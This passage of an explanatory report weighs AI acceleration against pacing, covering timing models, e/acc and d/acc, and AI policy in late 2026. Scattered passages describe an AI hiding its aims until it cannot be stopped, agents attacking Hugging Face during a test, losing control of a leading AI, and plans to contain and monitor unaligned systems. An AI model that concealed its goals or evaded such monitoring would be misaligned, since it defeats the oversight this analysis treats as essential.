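People may also object to a risk because everyone shares it. The calculation treats a 10% chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of a random 10% of people. Each individual is in equal danger either way, but only extinction ends every family, culture and project at once.

### How long to wait for a safer launch

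Nobody has to choose between launching now and never launching. If safety work lowers the risk over time, Bostrom's simplest model gives a best moment to launch, which comes when the risk has fallen to:

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, which he sets at 2.5% to match 40 remaining years of life, m₁ is the rate afterward, 0.07%, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the launch risk. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the best time to launch is when the risk is about 19%. Waiting another year would then lower the risk by about two percentage points, but about 2% of people would die during that year who would have survived an immediate launch.

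In the earlier example, which assumed the same rate of safety progress but included future generations, it was best to wait until the risk was 1%. Most of the gap between 19% and 1% comes from whether we count people who don't exist yet.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these waiting times for people who don't discount the future:

| Launch risk that safety work removes each year | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% | Risk starts at 80% |
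|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | 14 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A long wait makes sense when the starting risk is high and safety work moves at a moderate pace. If the work is very slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough.

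These waits are probably too short, even for someone who cares only about people alive today. The model uses a constant death rate of 2.5%, which gives the right average lifespan but implies about 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the actual number. Most people alive today are not old, so fewer of them would die during a short delay than the model predicts. With the actual death rate, it is best to launch once the risk has fallen to about 6%, rather than 19%. The difference shrinks over longer delays, as today's population ages.

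The best time to launch also varies from person to person. With 10% yearly safety progress, the formula puts it at the point where the risk is about 48% for someone who expects to live ten more years, and 13% for someone who expects to live sixty. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are healthy and comfortable, and that giving extra weight to the worst-off would shorten the wait. He thinks concern for relatives roughly cancels out, since old people may prefer a delay for their grandchildren's sake and young people may want to hurry for their grandparents'.

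Safety work may go faster once researchers have the finished system to study. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, this work removes 5% of the risk a year during the five years before AGI. The rate rises to 70% a year for about four months after AGI arrives, then falls to 25% a year for a year, and then falls further. If the risk starts at 50%, the best pause after AGI arrives is 1.3 years.

If people could also skip the five years of slow progress, then under the model they should, accepting a rise in the risk at launch from about 20% to 26% in exchange for arriving five years sooner. Bostrom sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström treats Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. His objection applies much more to the advice to hurry toward AGI than to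 the advice to pause once it exists.

The rates in that scenario are assumptions, and the strategy's value depends on how accurate they are. The strategy also requires a developer to pause late in a race with its rivals. A company with a two-month lead can't pause for 1.3 years and stay ahead unless its rivals pause too. Bostrom acknowledges that leads are currently short. He also lists ways a pause could backfire, such as by moving development to less careful countries or turning into a permanent ban.

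People could use safety tests to decide when to launch, instead of setting a fixed date. In another version of Bostrom's model, nobody knows how dangerous the system is, and riskier systems fail tests more often. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years, because good results justify an earlier launch, although the average risk rises slightly. Bostrom points out that tests help only if the people in charge let the results change their plans, and the committee in *AI 2027* has to decide whether to do so.

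### More money or more life

Charles Jones, the economist who compares bottlenecks to weak links, approaches the question through living standards. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that makes consumption grow at a rate g of 10% a year but carries a chance δ (delta) of ending the world each year. If people run the AI for T years, their expected welfare is proportional to:

e^(−δT) × u(c₀ × e^(gT))

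The first part is the chance of surviving. In the second, c₀ is consumption today, and u converts consumption into well-being:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) ÷ (1 − γ)

In the formula, the constant ū makes life better than death, which has a value of zero. The parameter γ (gamma) determines how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks. When γ is 1, the formula becomes ū + log c, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, without limit. When γ is 2 or more, well-being can never exceed ū, however rich people become.

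People should keep running the AI until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches g ÷ δ. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and consumption at about $40,000 per person, so a year of life is currently worth about six years of consumption. If the AI's risk is 1% a year, g ÷ δ is 10. People therefore keep it running until they are rich enough to value a year of life at ten years of consumption:

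| γ | Best time to run the AI at 1% risk a year | Consumption afterward | Total risk of extinction | Best time at 2% risk a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 times | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 times | 2% | 0 |

At a risk of 2% a year, g ÷ δ is 5, which is already below six, so people should never switch the AI on. Jones says he made up both risk levels for illustration. The model is useful for showing how much the answer changes when the risk doubles or when γ rises from 1 to 2. Nobody knows either number precisely enough to rely on the model for a date.

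If γ is 2, well-being today is 6 on Jones's figures and can never exceed 7, however much people consume. A one-time gamble on infinite consumption would therefore be worth taking only if the risk of extinction were below about 14%.

This ceiling doesn't apply to longer life. Lifetime well-being is roughly the number of years lived multiplied by well-being per year. Extra consumption can raise well-being per year from 6 to 7 at most, but halving the death rate would double the number of years. In exchange for that, the same person should accept an extinction risk of up to 50%, or about 23% if they discount the future by 3% a year. Jones finds that even people with a high γ may accept large risks if AI lowers mortality. He explains that longer life and extinction risk are "in the same units", since both change how many years people live.

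The case for taking large risks therefore depends much more on medicine than on wealth, and specifically on treatments that people couldn't get more safely. If narrower AI systems could slow aging, people would lose less by waiting for superintelligence. In Bostrom's example, people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. A 50-year delay would then carry a smaller risk of death than a ten-year delay does today. The case would also be much weaker if superintelligence couldn't greatly extend lives either, and much longer lives are among the least certain of Amodei's predictions.

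Jones also notes that extra consumption matters more to poor people than to rich people, so poor people should be willing to take bigger risks for it. However, rich countries could raise poor people's incomes by sharing what they already have, without risking extinction.

Another option is to spend more on safety. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) values a life at roughly $10 million, based on the choices Americans make. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. In most of his scenarios, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified even if the welfare of future generations is ignored. For the United States, that is more than $310 billion a year, according to Stanford GSB (2026), which quotes Jones as saying that the right amount is "way bigger than anything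 we're spending now".

Well-spent money could ease the tradeoff between speed and safety by accelerating safety progress. In Bostrom's simplest model, if the launch risk starts at 50%, increasing the yearly reduction in that risk from 10% to 50% shortens the best wait from nine years to four and lowers the risk at launch from 19% to about 3%. Nobody knows how much money that would take, or whether money alone would be enough.

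Small mistakes can change these models' results. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) extends Jones's model to include pauses. In August 2025, Houlden reported that an error in his code had stopped it from finding the best pause overall. After he corrected it, pausing was worthwhile in some cases where the original results had shown no pause.

### Getting through the danger faster

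Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020) that faster growth can make humanity safer in the long run, and he later developed the paper with the economist Philip Trammell. As Bostrom and Jones summarize the 2020 version, the risk of extinction rises as the economy grows but falls as people spend more on reducing it. Humanity may now be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to build terrible weapons but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Jones's model helps explain why this period might end. As people get richer, they value a year of life more relative to extra consumption, so they have more reason to pay for safety.

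For example, suppose the dangerous period lasts 50 years, with a 0.2% chance of extinction each year. The total risk is about 9.5%. If growth were twice as fast and the period lasted 25 years, the total would be about 5%. Faster growth would still help if it raised the yearly risk to 0.3%, but not if it more than doubled the yearly risk, to above 0.4%.

The argument works best for dangers that persist from year to year, such as the risk of nuclear war. It is weaker for superintelligence, because much of the risk comes from the launch itself, and launching sooner leaves less time to make it safe. Faster growth would help if safety research sped up just as much. But Jones's figures suggest that rich countries already have good reason to spend far more on AI safety than they do, so more wealth might not lead to more protection.

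### Learning before it is too late

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study when to adopt a technology that has large benefits but might do irreversible harm. According to Ruan, they find that gradual adoption can be best for society. Waiting is valuable because people may learn something that changes their decision.

Here is a simple example. A technology would bring benefits worth 1 a year for 20 years, but there is a 20% chance that it is harmful and would cause a permanent loss of 50. Adopting it everywhere now is worth:

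0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 50 = 6

If a year of waiting would reveal whether it is harmful, people could avoid the loss and miss only one year of benefits:

0.8 × 19 = 15.2

But if people could stop the harm after a year, limiting the total loss to 2.5, immediate adoption would be worth 15.5 and waiting would no longer be worthwhile. The uncertainty is the same in both cases, and the answer changes only because people can stop the harm in one of them.

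People often have to use a technology to learn about it, so it makes sense to start where mistakes do little harm. A hospital that tries an AI system, for example, learns from the system's errors. Ruan also notes that adoption should be slower when a technology's adopters don't bear all of its harms, as when a company releases an AI system and may pass much of the damage on to others.

A slow rollout also wouldn't expose an AI that behaved well until it was sure of winning, so people would still need interpretability or some other way to learn about its aims.

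Ruan criticizes models of growth and risk for measuring success only by consumption, total well-being or survival, which leaves out people's agency and how widely the gains are shared. This is a serious omission when judging a benign takeoff, because a permanent dictatorship in which everyone was rich and lived for centuries could score almost as highly as a society in which people still governed themselves.

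These are the assumptions that matter most:

| Question | Answer that favors speed | Answer that favors delay |
|---|---|---|
| Whose lives count? | Only people alive now, with extra weight for the old and sick | Future generations as well |
| What would success bring? | Much longer lives | Mostly higher consumption |
| Could safer technology bring the same benefits? | No | Yes, through narrower AI or ordinary medical research |
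| How much are extra years worth? | As much as the years people already expect | Less and less as life gets longer |
| How much do benefits centuries away count? | As much as benefits today | Much less, unless life soon after success would be far better |
| What would waiting do to the launch risk? | Very little, or safety work would finish quickly | Lower it steadily for many years |
| What about other dangers in the meantime? | They are large, and faster progress would reduce them | They are small compared with the launch risk |
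| Could people undo a mistake? | Yes | No, but they could learn about the danger first |
| How would a delay work in practice? | Development would move elsewhere, or the delay would never end | Rivals would comply, and development would resume once systems passed safety tests |

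## How accelerating AI differs from regulating it

Accelerating AI changes how much companies build and how soon, through computing power, energy, funding and lifted restrictions, while regulating it changes the conditions under which they build, release or use it. A government can do both at once, for example by approving a power station for a datacenter and requiring the company that runs the datacenter to report accidents. France did something similar with nuclear power after 1974, when a state-owned utility built most of the country's reactors in about 15 years under government safety supervision. Models of when to launch superintelligence treat speed as one quantity that somebody can turn up or down, but no government has a single control of that kind.

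Regulation can still slow AI, but some rules slow it much more than others. Suppose the best models gain 14 points a year on Epoch's index, their recent pace. A rule that adds a month of testing before each release would leave the best public models about 1 point lower than they would otherwise be. That gap wouldn't grow as long as companies trained their next models during the tests. A chip shortage that cut yearly progress by a quarter would leave the best models 3.5 points lower after one year and 17.5 lower after five.

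| Instrument | Who decides | Who bears the cost of an error | What people can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Acceleration:** permits and money for datacenters and power | National governments, local councils, investors | Investors and taxpayers if demand falls short; neighbors who pay more for electricity | They can stop the funding, but can't take back a model that a company has published |
| **Acceleration:** allowing more chip exports | National governments | The exporting country, if a rival catches up | They can stop sales, but can't easily recover delivered chips |
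| **Acceleration:** removing existing rules | Legislators, presidents, courts | People the rules would have protected | They can restore the rules, but can't undo harm done in the meantime |
| **Regulation:** published safety plans and incident reports | Legislators | Companies, if the paperwork is useless; the public, if the plans miss a danger | Nearly everything, unless the missed danger causes a disaster |
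| **Regulation:** tests before release | Regulators or auditors | People who wait for a useful system, or people harmed by a dangerous one that passed | They can release a delayed system later, but some people may have died waiting |
| **Regulation:** liability for harm | Courts and legislators | Companies, up to what they can pay; victims beyond that | They can pay for damaged property, but can't reverse deaths |
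| **Regulation:** rules on use, such as drug approval | Specialist regulators | Patients | They can grant or withdraw approval later, but can't reverse deaths |

As the table shows, a rule that delays a cure causes permanent losses even if a government later lifts it, though these losses are far smaller than the loss from extinction. People who favor caution are therefore only partly right when they argue, as they often do, that a government can reverse a rule but not a catastrophe.

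### Drug approval

The FDA decides whether a company may sell a drug in the United States. It does not control how many chips AI companies buy or how fast their models improve, but it has a large effect on when patients benefit from AI. In the earlier twelve-year example, making discovery ten times faster still leaves 7.5 years, seven of which are spent on trials and approval.

Halving the time for trials and approval would save 3.5 years with or without AI. That is 29% of the original twelve years, but 47% of the 7.5 years needed with AI. Approval rules therefore matter more as AI gets better, and a government that accelerated AI without changing the rules would waste much of the gain.

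Reform can also bring benefits forward without any progress in AI. In 1992, after years of pressure from AIDS activists, the FDA created a program to approve some drugs on early evidence, such as blood test results, if the company promises to confirm the benefit later. If a reform like that makes a drug that saves 10,000 lives a year available one year sooner, it saves 10,000 additional lives.

Faster approval also has risks. In the early 1960s an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better safety data. In countries that sold it, mothers who had taken it gave birth to more than 10,000 children with severe defects. Accelerationists are right that regulators have a reason to be too slow, because everyone can see the victims of a bad drug, while families rarely find out that a delayed drug would have saved someone. But that is a reason to change drug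 approval, whether or not AI continues to progress.

### Markets and external harm

The best-known case for acceleration is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), by Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies. He defines accelerationism as the "conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". He argues that no central planner knows enough to direct an economy, because the knowledge is spread among millions of buyers and sellers, and that companies lose customers when they serve them badly. He also cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that inventors keep only about 2% of the value of what they invent. If that is true of AI, companies have too little incentive to build it, and society would gain by helping them build more.

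Supporters of regulation answer that companies may also bear only a small part of the harm they cause. Suppose a company expects to make $100 million by releasing an AI system that, on Nordhaus's figure, is worth $5 billion to society. But the system has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, so the expected damage is $10 billion. If the company is worth $5 billion, it can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $50 million. The company therefore expects to gain $50 million on balance from a release that has an expected net cost to society of $5 billion.

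Andreessen would reply that regulators have bad incentives too. His list of enemies includes monopolies, cartels and regulatory capture, in which companies bend the rules in their own favor. Large companies can afford legal teams that start-ups can't. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports a similar warning from Matt Schruers, who heads a technology industry association, that inconsistent state rules would cost small businesses the most. Legislators can reduce this problem by exempting small companies. A federal bill that two members of Congress drafted in June 2026 put its main duties only on AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

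Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that a few pseudonymous writers started in 2022. One of them, "Beff Jezos", turned out to be the physicist Guillaume Verdon. The movement's *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* bases its argument for markets on a theorem about natural selection by the biologist Ronald Fisher:

rate at which average fitness rises ∝ variance in fitness

When companies train AI in different ways, those with better methods can win, and their methods spread. On this view, regulation slows improvement by making companies more alike.

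The argument is weak because the "fittest" AI in a market is the one that attracts the most money and chips, which may not be the one that is best for people. A chatbot that flatters lonely users into talking all night could easily outcompete an honest one. The forum discussion *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* identifies the main disagreement as whether markets align AI by themselves. Markets do penalize an AI that visibly cheats its customers, but they can't penalize one that hides its aims until nobody can stop it, and they do little for people who are harmed without having bought the product.

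Verdon's movement also claims that physics favors forms of life and intelligence that capture more energy, so speeding up AI follows the "will of the universe". A critic in *What are some good critiques of e/acc* calls this the naturalistic fallacy, because something can be natural without being good. One reader of the movement's notes compared its reasoning to that of a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because her body would make good fertilizer. According to the critic, supporters reply that fighting the universe is pointless. However, helping the universe along would also be pointless if the outcome were inevitable.

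Andreessen put "e/acc" in his Twitter handle and linked to two of the movement's anonymous leaders, as 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* reports. But Andreessen writes in his manifesto that machines work for people and always will, whereas the movement, according to the e/acc notes, has no particular loyalty to biological life and expects intelligence to move into machines in order to reach the stars. A future in which machines replaced people might be acceptable to e/acc, but it would not be a benign takeoff.

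### The cost of delay

Andreessen claims that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that letting people die when AI could have saved them is "a form of murder". His examples include deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. He is probably right that a delay would cause some deaths, but calling it murder goes too far, because the same standard would make an investor a murderer for backing a social network instead of a vaccine.

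Opponents of acceleration reply that moving too fast could be an irreversible mistake. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose president co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that work on safety has not kept up with AI's abilities, and that nobody understands even today's systems well enough to fully control them. Andreessen does not answer this argument in his manifesto. He lists "existential risk" among the names for a six-decade "demoralization campaign" against technology.

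The AI that saves lives and the AI that endangers everyone may also be different systems. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, a newsletter post by Zvi, interprets a public appeal against building superintelligence as leaving ordinary AI and its uses alone. Under such a limit, engineers could keep improving driverless cars and biologists could keep using today's models to design drugs. An accelerationist can fairly respond that Amodei's "virtual biologist" is already close to superintelligence. Limiting the most capable systems would do little to slow the reduction in car crashes, but it might greatly set back cures for cancer or aging.

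Andreessen's best historical evidence is nuclear power. He blames the Precautionary Principle for stopping reactors from replacing dirtier fuels. The principle is roughly that people should hold back a technology until they know it is safe. Coal smoke has killed far more people than reactor accidents, so in this case caution probably did more harm than good. He is less convincing when he writes that people invented the principle to stop civilian nuclear power, since historians usually trace it to German clean-air policy in the 1970s. France also built its reactors through the kind of central planning that he calls "doomed to fail". And engineers could learn from each reactor accident, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares expect that people would get no second chance after a first failure with superintelligence.

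### Rivalry with China

Andreessen warns that democracies with weak technology lose to "their autocratic rivals". David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, likewise said that a patchwork of state rules would endanger America's lead in the AI race (Los Angeles Times, *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation*, 2026).

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) explains why some people think a small lead in AI could be decisive. On this view, once AI does AI research, the leader improves faster than everyone else, then uses its AI to design weapons and defenses that could disarm its rivals with little loss to itself. The paper calls this the "dominance doctrine" and points out that it assumes the winner can control its AI. People who expect AI to cause human extinction largely agree with the doctrine about how fast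 AI will improve, but reject that assumption. If they are right, the leading country would be the first to lose control of its AI.

Even if control is possible, most existing rules require too little work to decide who wins a race. Writing a safety plan or reporting an accident takes a few staff out of thousands. Mandatory tests that took a year, however, could cost a country its lead if its rivals didn't have to run them. Rivalry is therefore a much stronger argument against long delays than against transparency.

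Beating China can also conflict with helping AI companies grow. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the government had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but that none had shipped by then and Nvidia later halted its H200 shipments. Selling those chips would accelerate AI worldwide but shrink America's lead. Someone who mainly fears China should therefore oppose sales that someone who wants acceleration for its own sake should welcome.

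### Premature rules and public trust

Regulators often have to write rules before they understand the technology. The e/acc notes argue that officials rely on models of society that are too simple to predict what a rule will do. Colorado's experience supports this argument. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the state passed a broad AI law in 2024, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one based on giving people notice, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against the original. Companies that had prepared for the original law wasted some of that effort.

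Butler (2025), in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*, answers that there is no evidence that AI companies can't comply with state laws. Butler runs a privacy group that campaigns for such laws, but the companies have strong reason to publish any such evidence. Rules that make companies report incidents also give legislators the information they need to write better rules later.

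Bans on regulating AI are risky because AI changes so quickly that a ban, like a law, can be out of date within three years. The June draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI. Keith reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

Another argument for regulation is that people won't accept AI they don't trust. In a March 2026 poll of 1,004 likely US voters by *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, a campaign for human control of AI, 80% wanted humans in charge with strong oversight and 10% wanted fast, lightly regulated development. The campaign wrote the question, and few people would oppose keeping humans in charge, so the 80% figure probably overstates support for any actual law. In an NBC exit poll cited by Lau and colleagues, more than half of voters in the November midterm elections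 said that AI and datacenters were a major factor in their vote. This shows that they care about the subject, but not which policy they want.

Distrust can slow AI directly. The White House's March 2026 legislative framework would bar states from regulating AI development but still let local authorities decide where datacenters go. A town council that blocks a datacenter over electricity prices may therefore have more power over the speed of AI than a state legislature that passes a safety law.

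Accelerationists can reply that heavy regulation did not make people trust nuclear power, and may have convinced them that it was dangerous. People often come to trust a technology by using it. This is a reasonable way to judge AI systems whose faults users can see, but people learn little from a good experience with a chatbot about whether a far more capable system would obey its makers.

### Speeding up protection first

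In 2002, Bostrom proposed differential technological development, a middle way between speeding everything up and slowing everything down. Society would delay dangerous technologies and accelerate the ones that protect against them.

For example, suppose that in 2026 people expect AI to make it easy to design a dangerous virus in four years, and expect a good defense in seven. The world would be exposed for three years, from 2030 to 2033. If research on both went twice as fast, the virus would be easy to design in 2028 and the defense would be ready in mid-2029, so exposure would last a year and a half. If only the defense research went twice as fast, the defense would be ready in mid-2029, before the virus became easy to design in 2030, and the world would not be exposed.

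General acceleration does help in this example, which is a point in Andreessen's favor. But it also brings the danger two years closer, giving governments less time to prepare in other ways. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has argued that growth must eventually reach physical limits, so in the long run it matters less how soon we reach them than whether we do so safely.

It is often hard to tell which technologies are protective. An AI that finds flaws in software helps both companies that want to fix them and criminals who want to exploit them. Who gets access first may then matter more than what scientists invent. A developer could give banks and hospitals the model a few months before anyone else, so that they have time to repair their systems.

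Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, turned this into a program called defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). He shares Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology but thinks that people have to choose its direction, because profit alone won't pick the safest one. The "d" also stands for decentralized and democratic. He wants technologies that protect people without giving a government or company power over them:

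- against disease, better ventilation, air filters and vaccines
- against hackers, secure hardware and cryptography that lets people prove a fact about themselves without revealing anything else
- against false information, tools such as Community Notes, in which users who usually disagree rate corrections to posts

Most of these defenses are worth having whether or not a takeoff happens, and they face much less opposition than limits on AI do. They also avoid the conflict between stopping terrorists and stopping dictators, because measures like air filters don't involve surveillance. But d/acc protects people much better against other people with AI than against a superintelligence, which could out-think every defender and would look for whatever the filters and passwords didn't cover.

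### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the premise that there will be a sudden transformation to speed up or slow down. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change nearly everything. They distinguish inventing better AI methods from building useful products, and both from the slow process of people and organizations changing their habits. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take similarly long, especially where mistakes are dangerous and people insist on evidence that a system is safe.

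They therefore prefer building resilience over restricting who can have AI. A request for a persuasive email doesn't reveal whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords, so they would rather improve email filters than depend on the model to refuse. They also argue that limiting powerful AI to a few companies would concentrate power and make society more fragile. *Stanford, are you awake?*, an open appeal on a Stanford website, borrows the phrase "normal technology" and asks for sector-specific rules like those for aviation.

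If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the change will take generations, so there will be no takeoff, benign or catastrophic. The slow gains companies report from AI fit their view so far.

Narayanan and Kapoor's "normal technology" view gives good reasons to expect slow benefits, but weaker reasons to expect that nothing dangerous can happen quickly. Slow adoption limits what AI does in hospitals and banks, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during a test, and no customer had to adopt them first. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that ordinary precautions, such as better isolation and fewer permissions, would have stopped the attack, which is plausible. An AI company that automated its own research could also move quickly without waiting for the rest of the economy.

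### What governments were doing in December 2026

The main US policy on the speed of AI development is *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025. It directs federal agencies to remove rules that slow AI development, approve datacenters and power lines faster, and promote exports of American AI. It also calls for interpretability research and screening of synthetic DNA orders, both of which supporters of differential development would welcome. Nonzero's *Is Marc Andreessen just flat-out dumb?* described Washington's AI policy as controlled by accelerationists, which was fair for most of 2025.

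The administration became somewhat more cautious in 2026. In June Trump ordered a voluntary system in which the government can examine frontier models before their release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). On September 29 he and the heads or representatives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised four layers of control:

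- internal monitoring of what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems
- an internal team that checks the monitoring
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems

The Accord is not a law. It names no common auditor or standard way of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so one company's audit could be much easier than another's. Its text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed at a later meeting to set up the internal team and hire the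 auditor by December 31, 2026, and to aim for the board committee's first compliance review by January 31, 2027. It is too early to tell whether the audits will be any good. The Accord could delay a model if a board committee insisted on repairs, but no company promised to stop at any particular level of danger.

California's SB 53, a binding law, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and protect employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois also has a frontier safety law, according to Tech Times. The California and New York laws require disclosure but don't require companies to get permission to train a model, so they barely affect the speed of development. They may affect it indirectly if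 a published incident frightens investors or voters.

The federal government has tried to override state AI laws, but Congress has so far not passed a statute to do so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that created a task force to sue states over their AI laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband money.

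The FRONTIER Act, from the two legislators behind the June draft, would bar states from adding certain new duties for AI developers. After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, began rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive. According to Lau and colleagues, her version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. These requirements would apply directly to the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion, though audits would make the loop easier to see without necessarily slowing it.

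Penalties may also be too small to change what the largest companies do. The June draft set fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A year-long violation could therefore cost up to $365 million. That could put a company with $500 million in revenue out of business, but it would be only 0.7% of revenue for a company with $50 billion.

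The EU's AI Act is stricter. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them, and developers of the largest models must also assess and reduce serious risks. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce those duties by demanding information, testing models itself, ordering a company to withdraw a model from the European market, and imposing fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue, or $1.5 billion for the company with $50 billion in revenue. A developer ordered to withdraw a model could still train its successor elsewhere.

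The EU has postponed another part of the Act, the rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and medical devices. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, which The National Law Review published in July 2026, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. These rules govern how AI is used, so the delay lets European employers and hospitals adopt it with fewer checks but gives developers no extra computing power.

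| Policy | Status in December 2026 | Effect on the speed of AI development |
|---|---|---|
| US AI Action Plan | Agencies are carrying it out | Raises it, if power and datacenters arrive sooner |
| US chip export rules | In force, and Congress is considering stricter ones | Slow it in China; may raise it elsewhere if the unsold chips go to other buyers |
| Local decisions on datacenters | Left to local authorities | Can slow it where computing power is scarce |
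| White House Accord | Signed, with first deadlines on December 31 and January 31 | None directly |
| State frontier laws | California's in force; New York's begins January 1, 2027 | Very little |
| FRONTIER Act | Not law; under revision | Probably little, unless audits lead to limits on automated research |
| EU rules on general-purpose models | The Commission can enforce them | Little; can delay or end sales in Europe |
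| EU rules on high-risk uses | Postponed to 2027 and 2028 | Almost none; the delay affects adoption |

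## Plans to slow development and keep the benefits

Supporters of pacing want governments to set a speed for AI development, which no policy in force in December 2026 does. They think most of the benefits of a benign takeoff could come from AI about as capable as the best human experts, while the worst danger comes from AI so much more capable than people that nobody can check its work. Governments could therefore let AI reach expert level, hold it there while it works on medicine and alignment, and allow superintelligence only once researchers know how to make it safe.

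*AI 2040*, the scenario with the citizen's dividend and 200-fold growth, is the most detailed plan of this kind. AI Futures Project calls it "Plan A" and "the least bad plan we currently know of". In Axios' *First look* (2026), project lead Thomas Larsen describes the aim as developing superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

### The deal and its schedule

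In the scenario, if there is no deal, AI takes over AI research in 2030 and superintelligence arrives within about a year. Kokotajlo expects faster progress and, according to Rodriguez and Cox, sees an even chance that AI will do all AI research by the end of 2028.

Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, a consultant's guide to the scenario, gives this schedule:

| Year | What happens in *AI 2040* |
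|---|---|
| 2027 | Congress passes a transparency law that changes little |
| 2028 | AI dominates the US presidential election |
| 2029 | The US proposes a deal and China accepts. Both declare their computing power and stop all new training, while existing models keep running |
| 2030 | Research resumes in the open, and most of the world has joined |
| 2030–2035 | Companies train stronger AI, up to a ceiling that the US and China raise together |
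| 2035 | AI matches top human experts in every field, and companies stop making it more capable |
| 2038–2039 | Alignment becomes a mature science, and people begin to trust AI systems |
| 2040 | Regulators loosen the limits, and a careful move to superintelligence begins |

The deal has four principles. Governments slow AI down whenever they need more time to be confident that it is safe. Companies publish nearly all their research but keep conversations with customers private. Dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders, so nobody has a monopoly. Finally, progress stays reversible. It comes more from bigger datacenters than from better algorithms, because people can switch off a datacenter but can't take back a leaked algorithm.

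The United States and China can each count the other's chips and inspect how companies use them, so neither has to trust the other. This is possible because a handful of factories make the chips that advanced AI needs, and most of those chips sit in datacenters too large to hide. Rodriguez and Cox report that the inspection equipment might add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of a new datacenter. To discourage cheating, China also builds its new datacenters in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, so that each country could easily seize or destroy the other's. The team calls this "mutually assured compute destruction".

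The AI of the late 2030s may not be aligned, so safety depends at first on containing it. Scott Alexander explains in *Introducing Plan A* that the datacenters' connections would be so slow that an AI would need decades to copy itself out. AI systems from other companies and countries would monitor it, and people would keep testing the defenses. He says these measures would not contain a superintelligence. Meanwhile, billions of expert-level AI systems would work on alignment, starting with ways to check that their own research was honest.

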